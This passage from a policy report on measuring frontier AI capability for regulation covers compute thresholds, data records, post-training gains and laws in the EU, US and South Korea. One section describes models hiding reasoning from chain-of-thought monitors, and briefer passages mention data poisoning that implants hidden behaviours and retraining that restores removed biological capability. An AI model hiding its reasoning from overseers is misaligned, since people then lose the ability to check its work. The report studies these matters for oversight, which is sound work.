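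*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. After less than one hour of further training on an H100 chip, the model could predict the genome of a virus it had not seen about as well as it predicted harmless sequences, if that training included closely related species. It generalised much less well to more distant relatives. The researchers also found that Evo 2's internal values contained information useful for predicting viral mutations before the further training.

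### Proposals for graded access

Such evidence has led some researchers to favour controlling the data itself. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much each type of data is likely to contribute to dangerous capabilities.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
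| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with logs of who used the data |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | Measurements of traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
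| 4 | Data on more transmissible, more virulent or immune-evading variants of potential pandemic viruses | Screening in advance, with the strictest controls |

In a secure environment, researchers bring their code to the data and can take out only results that have passed a check. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write objective rules for classifying data, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would apply to private laboratories as well as government-funded ones.

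The proposed governance rules cover only newly created data, so they would not stop retraining on public sequences, as Maiwald and colleagues did. They could still matter for future laboratory measurements, which are expensive to produce and which Bloomfield and colleagues expect to be especially useful for dangerous capabilities. That expectation is uncertain because some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses reproduce. If this becomes common, the levels will need revision.

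Access controls could also delay useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about the first days of a new outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting restrictions on data about pathogens that cause a significant outbreak, but officials would first have to recognise the outbreak and act, and researchers might need the data within hours.

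A shared classification would help developers even without access controls. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the framework, says developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some guess and voluntarily exclude viral data. For language models, *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology questions models should refuse, recommends removing the most dangerous category of content from pretraining and giving verified scientists access to a less dangerous one.

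### What can a data record miss?

Small amounts of training data can have large effects, so measuring data by percentage can make dangerous material look negligible. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. A language classifier would have labelled those documents as English and detected almost no French. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents an attacker must plant to give a model a hidden behaviour stayed nearly constant as datasets grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The attack was no less effective even though the planted documents' share of the data fell by a factor of about 40.

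Developers also make mistakes when they label data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that tolerates such errors better than filtering does. The method confines hazardous knowledge to a set of parameters that the developer can then remove. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a related design with separate modules for subjects such as virology. For such models, a record that the training data included virology does not show whether a particular user can access that knowledge.

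A model can also use information that was never in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models trained on filtered data a passage containing the answer to each hazardous question, and the models answered well. An AI agent with a search engine could find some of these passages itself. This may help little when a person could run the same search, but an agent that can find, combine and apply many papers could still save that person a lot of work. Whether models can work out dangerous facts from harmless data alone is an open question, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

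Developers have strong reasons not to publish full records. A good data mixture is expensive to discover and easy for a rival to copy. A list of books and websites can also give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit, so a developer that discloses more than its competitors takes on more legal risk. In biology, publication can be dangerous because a list of the data a developer removed would show an attacker what to put back. O'Brien et al. and Maiwald et al. both withheld their filtered data for safety reasons.

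Public descriptions of filtering are often vague as a result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, says that the developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, and that future filtering will target individual harms, but it does not say how much data the developer removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that such omissions make it hard to compare developers' methods.

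### Which data facts are worth a regulator's effort?

Token counts, the number of passes over the data, and approximate shares by source, language and subject are easy to collect if a developer records them for each training stage. Regulators can use them to correct a misleading compute figure and to see which skills a developer is trying to improve. A complete inventory of documents would take far more work and add little, because source lists predict quality poorly.

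Records of specific hazardous data deserve the most effort. A regulator could name a few categories, starting with viral sequences and laboratory measurements of dangerous traits, and ask developers in confidence whether they used such data at any stage of training. For filtered categories, developers would report the filtering method, the amount removed and the share of hazardous documents in a hand-checked sample that the filter missed. Document counts would be more useful here than percentages.

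Lists of reinforcement learning tasks also seem worth collecting, especially for programming, cybersecurity and biology. Developers choose these tasks deliberately, and officials could respond to a sudden increase in tasks on one subject by testing the model's skill in that subject before release.

Claims that a model lacks certain knowledge need to be tested on the finished model. Evaluators could ask a closed model hazardous questions with and without giving it search tools. For a downloadable model, they should also retrain it on relevant data and report how much data and compute it took to restore the capability.

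## What do architecture, training method and use after training change?

A model's architecture is a weak guide to its capability. Reinforcement learning, distillation, longer reasoning and software tools can all raise capability sharply while adding little to the recorded training compute. Developers can report what they did during training in some detail, but they know only part of what customers do with the model afterwards. Some of these choices also affect whether people can follow a model's reasoning, which matters for oversight even when capability stays the same.

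| Mechanism | Trace it leaves | What a developer can report |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts design | Model files; memory and computation per token | Total and active parameters |
| Modalities and context length | Behaviour that any user can see | Accepted inputs and outputs; scores on long texts |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Training logs, task sets and graders | Compute, tasks, and scores before and after |
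| Distillation | Stored teacher outputs; bills from another company | The teacher, and the kind and amount of output |
| Longer reasoning | Usage logs held by whoever runs the model | Scores at several inference budgets |
| Tools and scaffolds | Software outside the model, often on a customer's computers | The tools and scaffolds used in testing |

### Architecture, modalities and context length

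A mixture-of-experts design lets a model store more knowledge without a matching increase in computation. It saves much less memory than computation, because the system has to keep every expert in memory. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters fill more than eight 80-gigabyte chips. Total and active parameter counts are easy to report but mainly useful for correcting other figures. They don't show whether the developer trained the experts well.

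A model's modalities, such as text and images, determine which tasks are possible. For example, a model that cannot read images cannot operate a program from screenshots. Modalities also affect the consequences when a model fails. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on capability gains that come from outside the base model, points out that developers now use models trained on images and text to control robots. An invented fact that would be a nuisance in a chatbot's answer could injure someone if a robot acted on it.

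Context length is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A long context lets a model work on a whole program, or keep a record of what it has done during a long task. A model may accept a long document and still overlook most of it, so scores on long texts are more informative than the advertised maximum.

Long contexts also take a lot of computation. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and represents each token with 16,384 numbers. For a token that comes 128,000 tokens into a text, attention takes about 1.06 × 10¹² operations, while calculations with the model's parameters take about 8.1 × 10¹¹. An estimate based only on parameter count will therefore understate the compute used by an operator that serves many long documents.

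### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was a turning point. Epoch AI compared it, at its highest reasoning setting, with GPT-4o, the model Epoch thinks OpenAI built it from. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Epoch estimates that the additional training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Under the corrected scaling law, 10% more pretraining would have removed less than 2% of the avoidable loss.

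Epoch's comparison involves some guesswork, since OpenAI disclosed neither o1's base model nor its compute. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis go further and state that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that post-training produced 18 months of improvement. If they are right, a regulator that tracked only pretraining runs would have had nothing new to record when those models came out.

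DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example because DeepSeek released the base model. According to Epoch, it scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 training steps. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. But R1-Zero also learned to write longer solutions, as o1 does, so neither shows how much of the gain would remain if the model had to answer immediately.

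Epoch uses such cases to argue that compute-based policies have three problems. An operation used for reasoning training can add much more capability than one used for pretraining. Developers also use a lot of compute on work that a simple sum of pretraining and post-training leaves out, such as training the models that grade answers. What users can do with a model also depends partly on the tools around it. Like Heim and Koessler, Epoch still thinks compute is useful for choosing which models to examine, and it suggests adding evaluations or rules for particular applications and organisations.

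A compute figure for reinforcement learning is hard to interpret without details of the base model, the problems and the grader. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that results depend on how the base model interacts with the set of problems as well as on total compute. This is plausible because a model learns little from problems it always or never solves. The grader also matters because a weak one could waste a large amount of compute by rewarding wrong answers. OpenAI researchers gave much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a "universal verifier" that judged the model's work.

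Developers could report compute alongside scores from before and after reinforcement learning, using the same inference budget for both tests. They already save intermediate versions of their models, so the extra work would be small. A large jump in cybersecurity scores, for example, would give officials a reason to examine the reinforcement learning stage more closely, even if it used only a few per cent of the compute.

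### How do developers divide their compute?

The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning has grown quickly. According to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, developers made progress from 2018 to 2023 mainly by scaling up pretraining. OpenAI increased pretraining compute a million-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, which it soon withdrew. The industry turned to reinforcement learning.

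Epoch estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. That rate could not last long, because reasoning training that starts at a tenth of pretraining compute catches up after one tenfold increase and can then grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute budget.

At least one company seems to have passed that point. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the programming-tool company Cursor disclosed that it used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. Digital Applied concludes that the same is now true of frontier labs in general, but Cursor is poor evidence for that because it makes a specialised model for programming, where answers are unusually easy to check.

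Experiments suggest that reinforcement learning should take a larger share of training compute as budgets grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) combines a scaling law for pretraining with a fitted formula for the rewards a model earns after reinforcement learning. For each model size, the researchers considered 260 compute budgets and 400 ways to split each one. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget. They calculated these results without training a model for every split, and their largest budget was 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold, so the direction of the trend is more believable than any particular percentage.

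Pretraining still matters in these experiments. With the same compute for reinforcement learning, models with a lower pretraining loss earned higher rewards, and models pretrained on more data improved faster as reinforcement learning continued. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has fixed the problems that held back its pretraining and can now scale it up again. A regulator therefore needs figures for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and shouldn't assume that the balance between them will keep moving in one direction.

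Officials should not compare one company's split between pretraining and reinforcement learning in FLOP with another's in chip-hours, because the same operation can take more chip time in one stage than in the other. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, which involves generating text and so uses chips less efficiently. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. A developer that divided its operations equally between the two stages would therefore spend about two-thirds of its chip-hours on reinforcement learning.

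Both stages together also use only part of the compute a company spends on developing its models. Epoch found that final training runs took a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest includes experiments and abandoned runs.

Recent evidence on inference is harder to express as a single ratio. A developer chooses how much compute to use for training, but total inference compute depends on how many people use the model and how long it reasons for each of them. A large total could come from millions of simple questions or a few very long research tasks, so compute per task is more useful for judging capability.

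### Distillation and other ways to reuse a model

A student model can learn from its teacher's text or from its logits, the teacher's scores for every possible next token. Logits carry more information because they show which other tokens were likely. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

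Distillation leaves different traces depending on who owns the teacher model. A company that distils its own model has the teacher, the logits and the logs, as Meta did when it used Llama 4 Behemoth to help train smaller Llama 4 models. A company that learns from a competitor's model usually has only text, which may look like any other dataset once stored. The competitor may notice an unusual volume of requests, but it can't see what the customer does with the answers. Officials are unlikely to be able to tell from a finished model which other models produced its training data, so they should ask the developer.

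Developers sometimes rely on a stronger model without copying its logits. Epoch estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's Phi-4 with GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pretraining Phi-4. The developer of Kimi K2 used models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. A list of teacher models should include models used in these ways, because they shape what the new model learns even if it never imitates their answers.

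Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much more capable a model can be than its recorded training compute suggests, through four loopholes: fine-tuning, model expansion, inference, and reuse such as distillation. They estimate that expanding an existing model takes 20% to 76% less training compute than training a larger one from scratch.

Their figures for the compute saved by distillation range from 2.5-fold to 50-fold, partly because the examples measure different things. The 2.5-fold saving comes from comparing distilled models with equally good models trained without a teacher. The largest savings come from comparing a student with a bigger teacher that it may not fully match. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to tenfold, treating a reused model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP as though it had taken up to 10²⁵. That is a sensible upper limit for deciding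 which models to test, but it is too high for many individual models.

They also recommend counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They calculated that 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by 2%, which they consider the smallest reliable improvement. But they treated all of the loss as avoidable. Under the corrected scaling law, a model like Chinchilla would need about five times its original compute to lower its total loss by 2%. Loss is also a poor measure of what post-training does. If Epoch's estimate for o1 is right, a 15% cut-off would have excluded the training that raised o1's MATH score from 50% to 95%.

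### Longer reasoning at the time of use

A model can use more inference compute by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by trying a problem many times and choosing the best answer. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvement an inference gain. They explain that it was small in earlier models and grew once reinforcement learning had trained models to use longer reasoning well.

Inference gains can help a smaller or weaker model catch up. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen3 that repeatedly combined its own candidate answers and performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

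Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. They caution that these figures are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

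Whether it is worth replacing training compute with more reasoning per answer depends mostly on how many answers someone needs. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. A thousand times as much reasoning takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If this lets a developer train with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, the extra inference would use up the saving after about 500 million answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, so its developer has good reason to train a stronger model, while someone who needs a few hundred very good answers does not. Misuse may well involve only a few answers, so a model's performance at its ordinary commercial settings is a poor guide to what a determined user could get from it.

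Mertens and colleagues found that growth in compute explained most of the progress of the best models up to early 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) therefore overstates the case in concluding that it is now "empirically false at the frontier" that training compute determines capability. Its point that rules based on training compute do not cover inference is more convincing.

No developer can report everything a model might do with unlimited inference compute, but it can report scores at several compute budgets and show whether they were still rising at the largest one. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing what someone with particular resources could get from the model in a given time. For example, a developer might test what a small criminal group could achieve with $10,000 of computing in a month. The result would need updating as prices fall. In a reply to Ord about inference costs,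 Epoch AI argues that reaching a given capability quickly becomes cheaper, so a capability that only a government could afford at a model's release may later be affordable for a small company.

### Tools, scaffolds and restricted data

Tools give a model abilities that its parameters lack. A search engine can supply recent facts, and a program interpreter can do exact arithmetic and test code. Epoch gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which scored much higher with tools than without, although its training compute was the same.

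Goemans and colleagues call such improvements systems gains. Their main example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run a spying campaign. Most scaffolds do not extend what the best models can do, but a good one can spread freely once its design is public.

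The effect of a scaffold changes as models improve. A basic set of instructions or simple tools may add less to a strong model, which can already manage without them. Complex scaffolds can add more, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes over a long series of steps. A developer who tests a new model with last year's scaffold can therefore underestimate the model's capability.

Goemans and colleagues use the term asset gain for improvements that depend on something the developer does not have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. They cite research suggesting that a specialised dataset can improve performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute would. They accept that asset gains are hard to estimate because few people can test them. But few organisations hold such assets, and many of those are governments, which could run their own tests.

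The developer knows which tools it sells and which it used in its evaluations, and can report both. It usually has little information about a customer's private scaffold, and none about one built around a downloaded model. A report should also include the date the developer last updated its tests. Most current models do not learn continually after release. If future models do, their parameters will change and even a detailed record of training will go out of date.

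### Do base models still set the limit?

One objection is that scaffolds and longer reasoning work only as well as the base model allows. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this. Big Sleep and other well-known agents used models at or near the frontier, and giving older models more inference compute achieved little. The pretraining experiments described earlier also support the objection, since better base models gained more from reinforcement learning.

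The researchers reply that even if the best base models set the upper limit on capability, inference and scaffolding make widely available models more capable, so more people become able to cause serious harm. They want governments to keep regulating models and add measures aimed at the companies, systems and cloud services that use them. Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would share responsibility with other companies under some of these proposals, but that does not make their argument wrong.

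The reply is convincing for capabilities that become dangerous at a fixed level. If finding a certain kind of software flaw takes a particular amount of skill, it matters little that a newer model is far better at it. For capabilities where attackers and defenders compete, the gap between the best models and the rest matters more, and the base model is still the better thing to track. In either case, records of the base model help officials identify the systems that a good scaffold is likely to improve most, which are the ones to test with the most elaborate tools.

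### Reasoning that a model does not write out

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Companies often use one AI model to check another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. A plan to cheat on a task may appear there before the model does anything wrong.

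In an earlier study, OpenAI found that monitors reading the chain of thought caught much more than those that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that the opportunity to monitor models this way might not last, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed even under good conditions.

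That warning became more pressing with the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes safety researchers' concern that the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. A model performs many calculations before it produces each token, and if those calculations are enough to solve a problem, it does not need to write down the steps.

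*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found, in UK AISI's tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Both times are estimates, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning a long task in the real world.

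The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test shows what they can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use. The results still weaken a more reassuring finding from March, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning.

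OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a November study by Wang and colleagues, links these changes to decisions made during development. It measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models reasoned better without writing if their base model had lower perplexity, meaning that it predicted text better. Some changes in architecture also improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

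Perplexity is another way to express loss. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.2, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because better prediction generally makes a model more capable. If Wang and colleagues are right, ordinary progress in pretraining also makes models harder to oversee, even when nobody intends it.

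Architecture matters more here than it does for predicting capability. The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token. Each extra pass gives the model more room to reason without writing, but does not increase the parameter count. Developers should therefore report how many layers of calculation come before each token, counting a layer again each time it is reused.

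OpenAI's earlier study found that a small model reasoning for longer could match a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, though it used more inference compute. A rule that penalised long reasoning could therefore push developers towards larger models that write down less of their reasoning, which complicates the case for treating inference compute as a loophole.

Developers already report some of this information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, including an external evaluation by UK AISI, and Constantin notes that the European Union's code of practice includes such reporting in a filing to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI has also published how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of task its finished models can complete without written reasoning, and draganover wants all frontier labs to do the same. Perplexity figures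 from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on the test text and on how each model splits it into tokens. Task length is easier to compare, provided that every developer uses the same problems and doesn't let the model write anything before it answers.

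## Which indicators do laws use, and which models do they catch?

Training compute is the main indicator in the laws on advanced AI now in force. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while California, New York and South Korea set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP. Lawmakers in California now want to lower the state's threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and to sort companies by how much they spend on research.

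| Regime | Indicator and level | Consequence | Who can change the level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation and copyright duties | European Commission, by revising its guidelines | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties on evaluation, incidents and security | Commission, by delegated act | Duties apply since August 2025 |
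| EU AI Act, designation | Seven criteria in Annex XIII | Same duties as above | Commission, by delegated act | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the strictest duties | Safety publications and incident reports | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue | Safety framework and incident reports | Legislature | Enacted; applies from January 2027 |
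| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus conditions on technology and impact | Risk assessment and management | Government, by presidential decree | In force since January 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, AB 1 | 10²⁵ FLOP; $100 million a year on frontier research and development | Risk assessments, wider incident reports, resident evaluators | Legislature | Introduced December 7, 2026 |
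| California, SB 27 | 10²⁵ FLOP; $1 billion a year on frontier research and development | Limits on research compute and on internal use of new models | Office of Emergency Services could adjust the limits | Introduced December 7, 2026 |
| US, SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities, or inputs to development; level for the regulator to set | Government could bound growth and block release | Commerce Department | Discussion draft |

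### The EU's lower line

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it sets no compute threshold. The European Commission added one in its guidelines because it thought a precise list of tasks would be unworkable. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That much compute is typical for training a model with a billion parameters, the size mentioned in the Act's preamble, on a large amount of data. The Commission changed the threshold to 10²³ FLOP after a public consultation, having decided that its examples of models below that level were academic and non-profit research projects that the law should not cover.

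The type of output matters because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission's examples include a chess program and a weather model that fall outside the definition even though each was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. A speech transcription model trained with the same compute passes the numerical test but is still not general-purpose if it only does transcription well. An unusually versatile model below the compute threshold can count as general-purpose.

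These exceptions are useful because the 10²³ FLOP threshold sometimes classifies models poorly. Of the two small models compared earlier, the one with 600 million parameters is above the threshold and the one with 3.8 billion is below it, although the scaling law predicts that the larger model is better.

Under the guidelines' one-third rule for modified models, described earlier, a company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

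### Rebutting the EU presumption, and designating a smaller model

Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it has to present well-supported arguments that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that does not present systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its classification and the provider has to meet the stricter duties.

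The definition is relative to the frontier, so providers can argue for an exemption more easily as the frontier advances. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was among the largest in the world in 2023 but could be well behind the leaders in 2026. Low compute alone would not justify an exemption, though, because efficient models can perform far better than their compute suggests. Test results would be stronger evidence. If most models just above the threshold deserve an exemption, the Commission would do better to raise the threshold than to rely on a rule meant for exceptional cases.

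The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, whose text appears in Prighter's *Annex XIII*:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset, measured for example in tokens
- training compute, or substitutes such as estimated cost, training time or energy use
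- the kinds of input and output, including special types such as biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users.

Only one of the seven criteria includes a number, and reaching it does not make designation automatic. The Annex doesn't say how to weigh the criteria. A developer therefore can't work out before training whether the Commission will designate its model, although California says a good definition should, among other things, make this possible. But the EU can reach models that a compute threshold misses. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the threshold, but the Commission could consider its benchmark scores and its users. A provider can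 ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Like the chess program, a model that only predicts proteins would probably not count as general-purpose, so the Commission could not designate it, whatever its risks.

### The 10²⁶ line in the United States and South Korea

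President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same general threshold and the same phrase, "integer or floating-point operations", but neither it nor any other law now in force has a separate threshold for biological models.

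Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that focusing on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, also focuses on the largest models but requires less of their developers.

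Under SB 53, anyone who trains a frontier model, or begins to, is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year are large frontier developers and have further duties. According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns.

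Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue threshold can miss developers at the frontier. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had no product to sell would not count as a large frontier developer.

California's legislature acknowledges in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The recommendations from the California Department of Technology's annual review must follow any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. A federal threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore create pressure to change California's.

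New York's RAISE Act originally had a cost threshold as well as a compute threshold. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, which directly addressed the teacher-and-student gap described earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law, though some differences remain, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that both states put duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered compute providers and auditors.

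Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as inspired by SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as legislation built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can change it without a new act of parliament. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and also requires that the system use the most advanced technology and be capable of seriously affecting people's lives, safety or rights. Officials have to judge whether a system above the threshold meets these other two conditions.

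### Which models are above the lines?

Public compute figures are available mostly for older and open models. The table uses the estimates from earlier sections.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model with 3 billion parameters | 6 × 10²¹ | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |

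Two recent public statements about the compute used by current frontier models seem to conflict. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that this threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models.

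Both could be right, because McCandlish was talking about most of one company's released models, which come in several sizes, and Sacks was talking about the leading models in the industry. A rich company could do a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips almost ten months at 40% of their peak speed, and newer chips are faster.

Neither statement gives a figure for any particular model or explains the counting method, and the choice of method can change the total a lot. McCandlish's statement also covers only released models, so it leaves out any larger, unreleased teacher model.

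If McCandlish is right, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic can still be a frontier developer, because one model above the compute threshold is enough. But the law attaches important duties to individual frontier models, so those duties would not cover most of Anthropic's models, including the most capable AI that many customers use.

### Should the US line fall to 10²⁵?

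AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7, 2026, would rewrite much of SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a supporter of the bill, reports that AB 1 would lower the threshold for models to 10²⁵ FLOP. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, wants to lower the threshold that determines which companies must make safety plans and report incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

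The best argument for the change is that training has become more efficient. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would roughly restore the law's original reach by September 2027. The equivalent threshold would be 4 × 10²⁵ if efficiency improves 1.57-fold a year, and 10²⁴ if it improves tenfold.

The EU already uses a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so a developer that sells there has to know whether its models exceed it. Checking models against the same threshold for an American law would add little work, even if that law imposed different duties.

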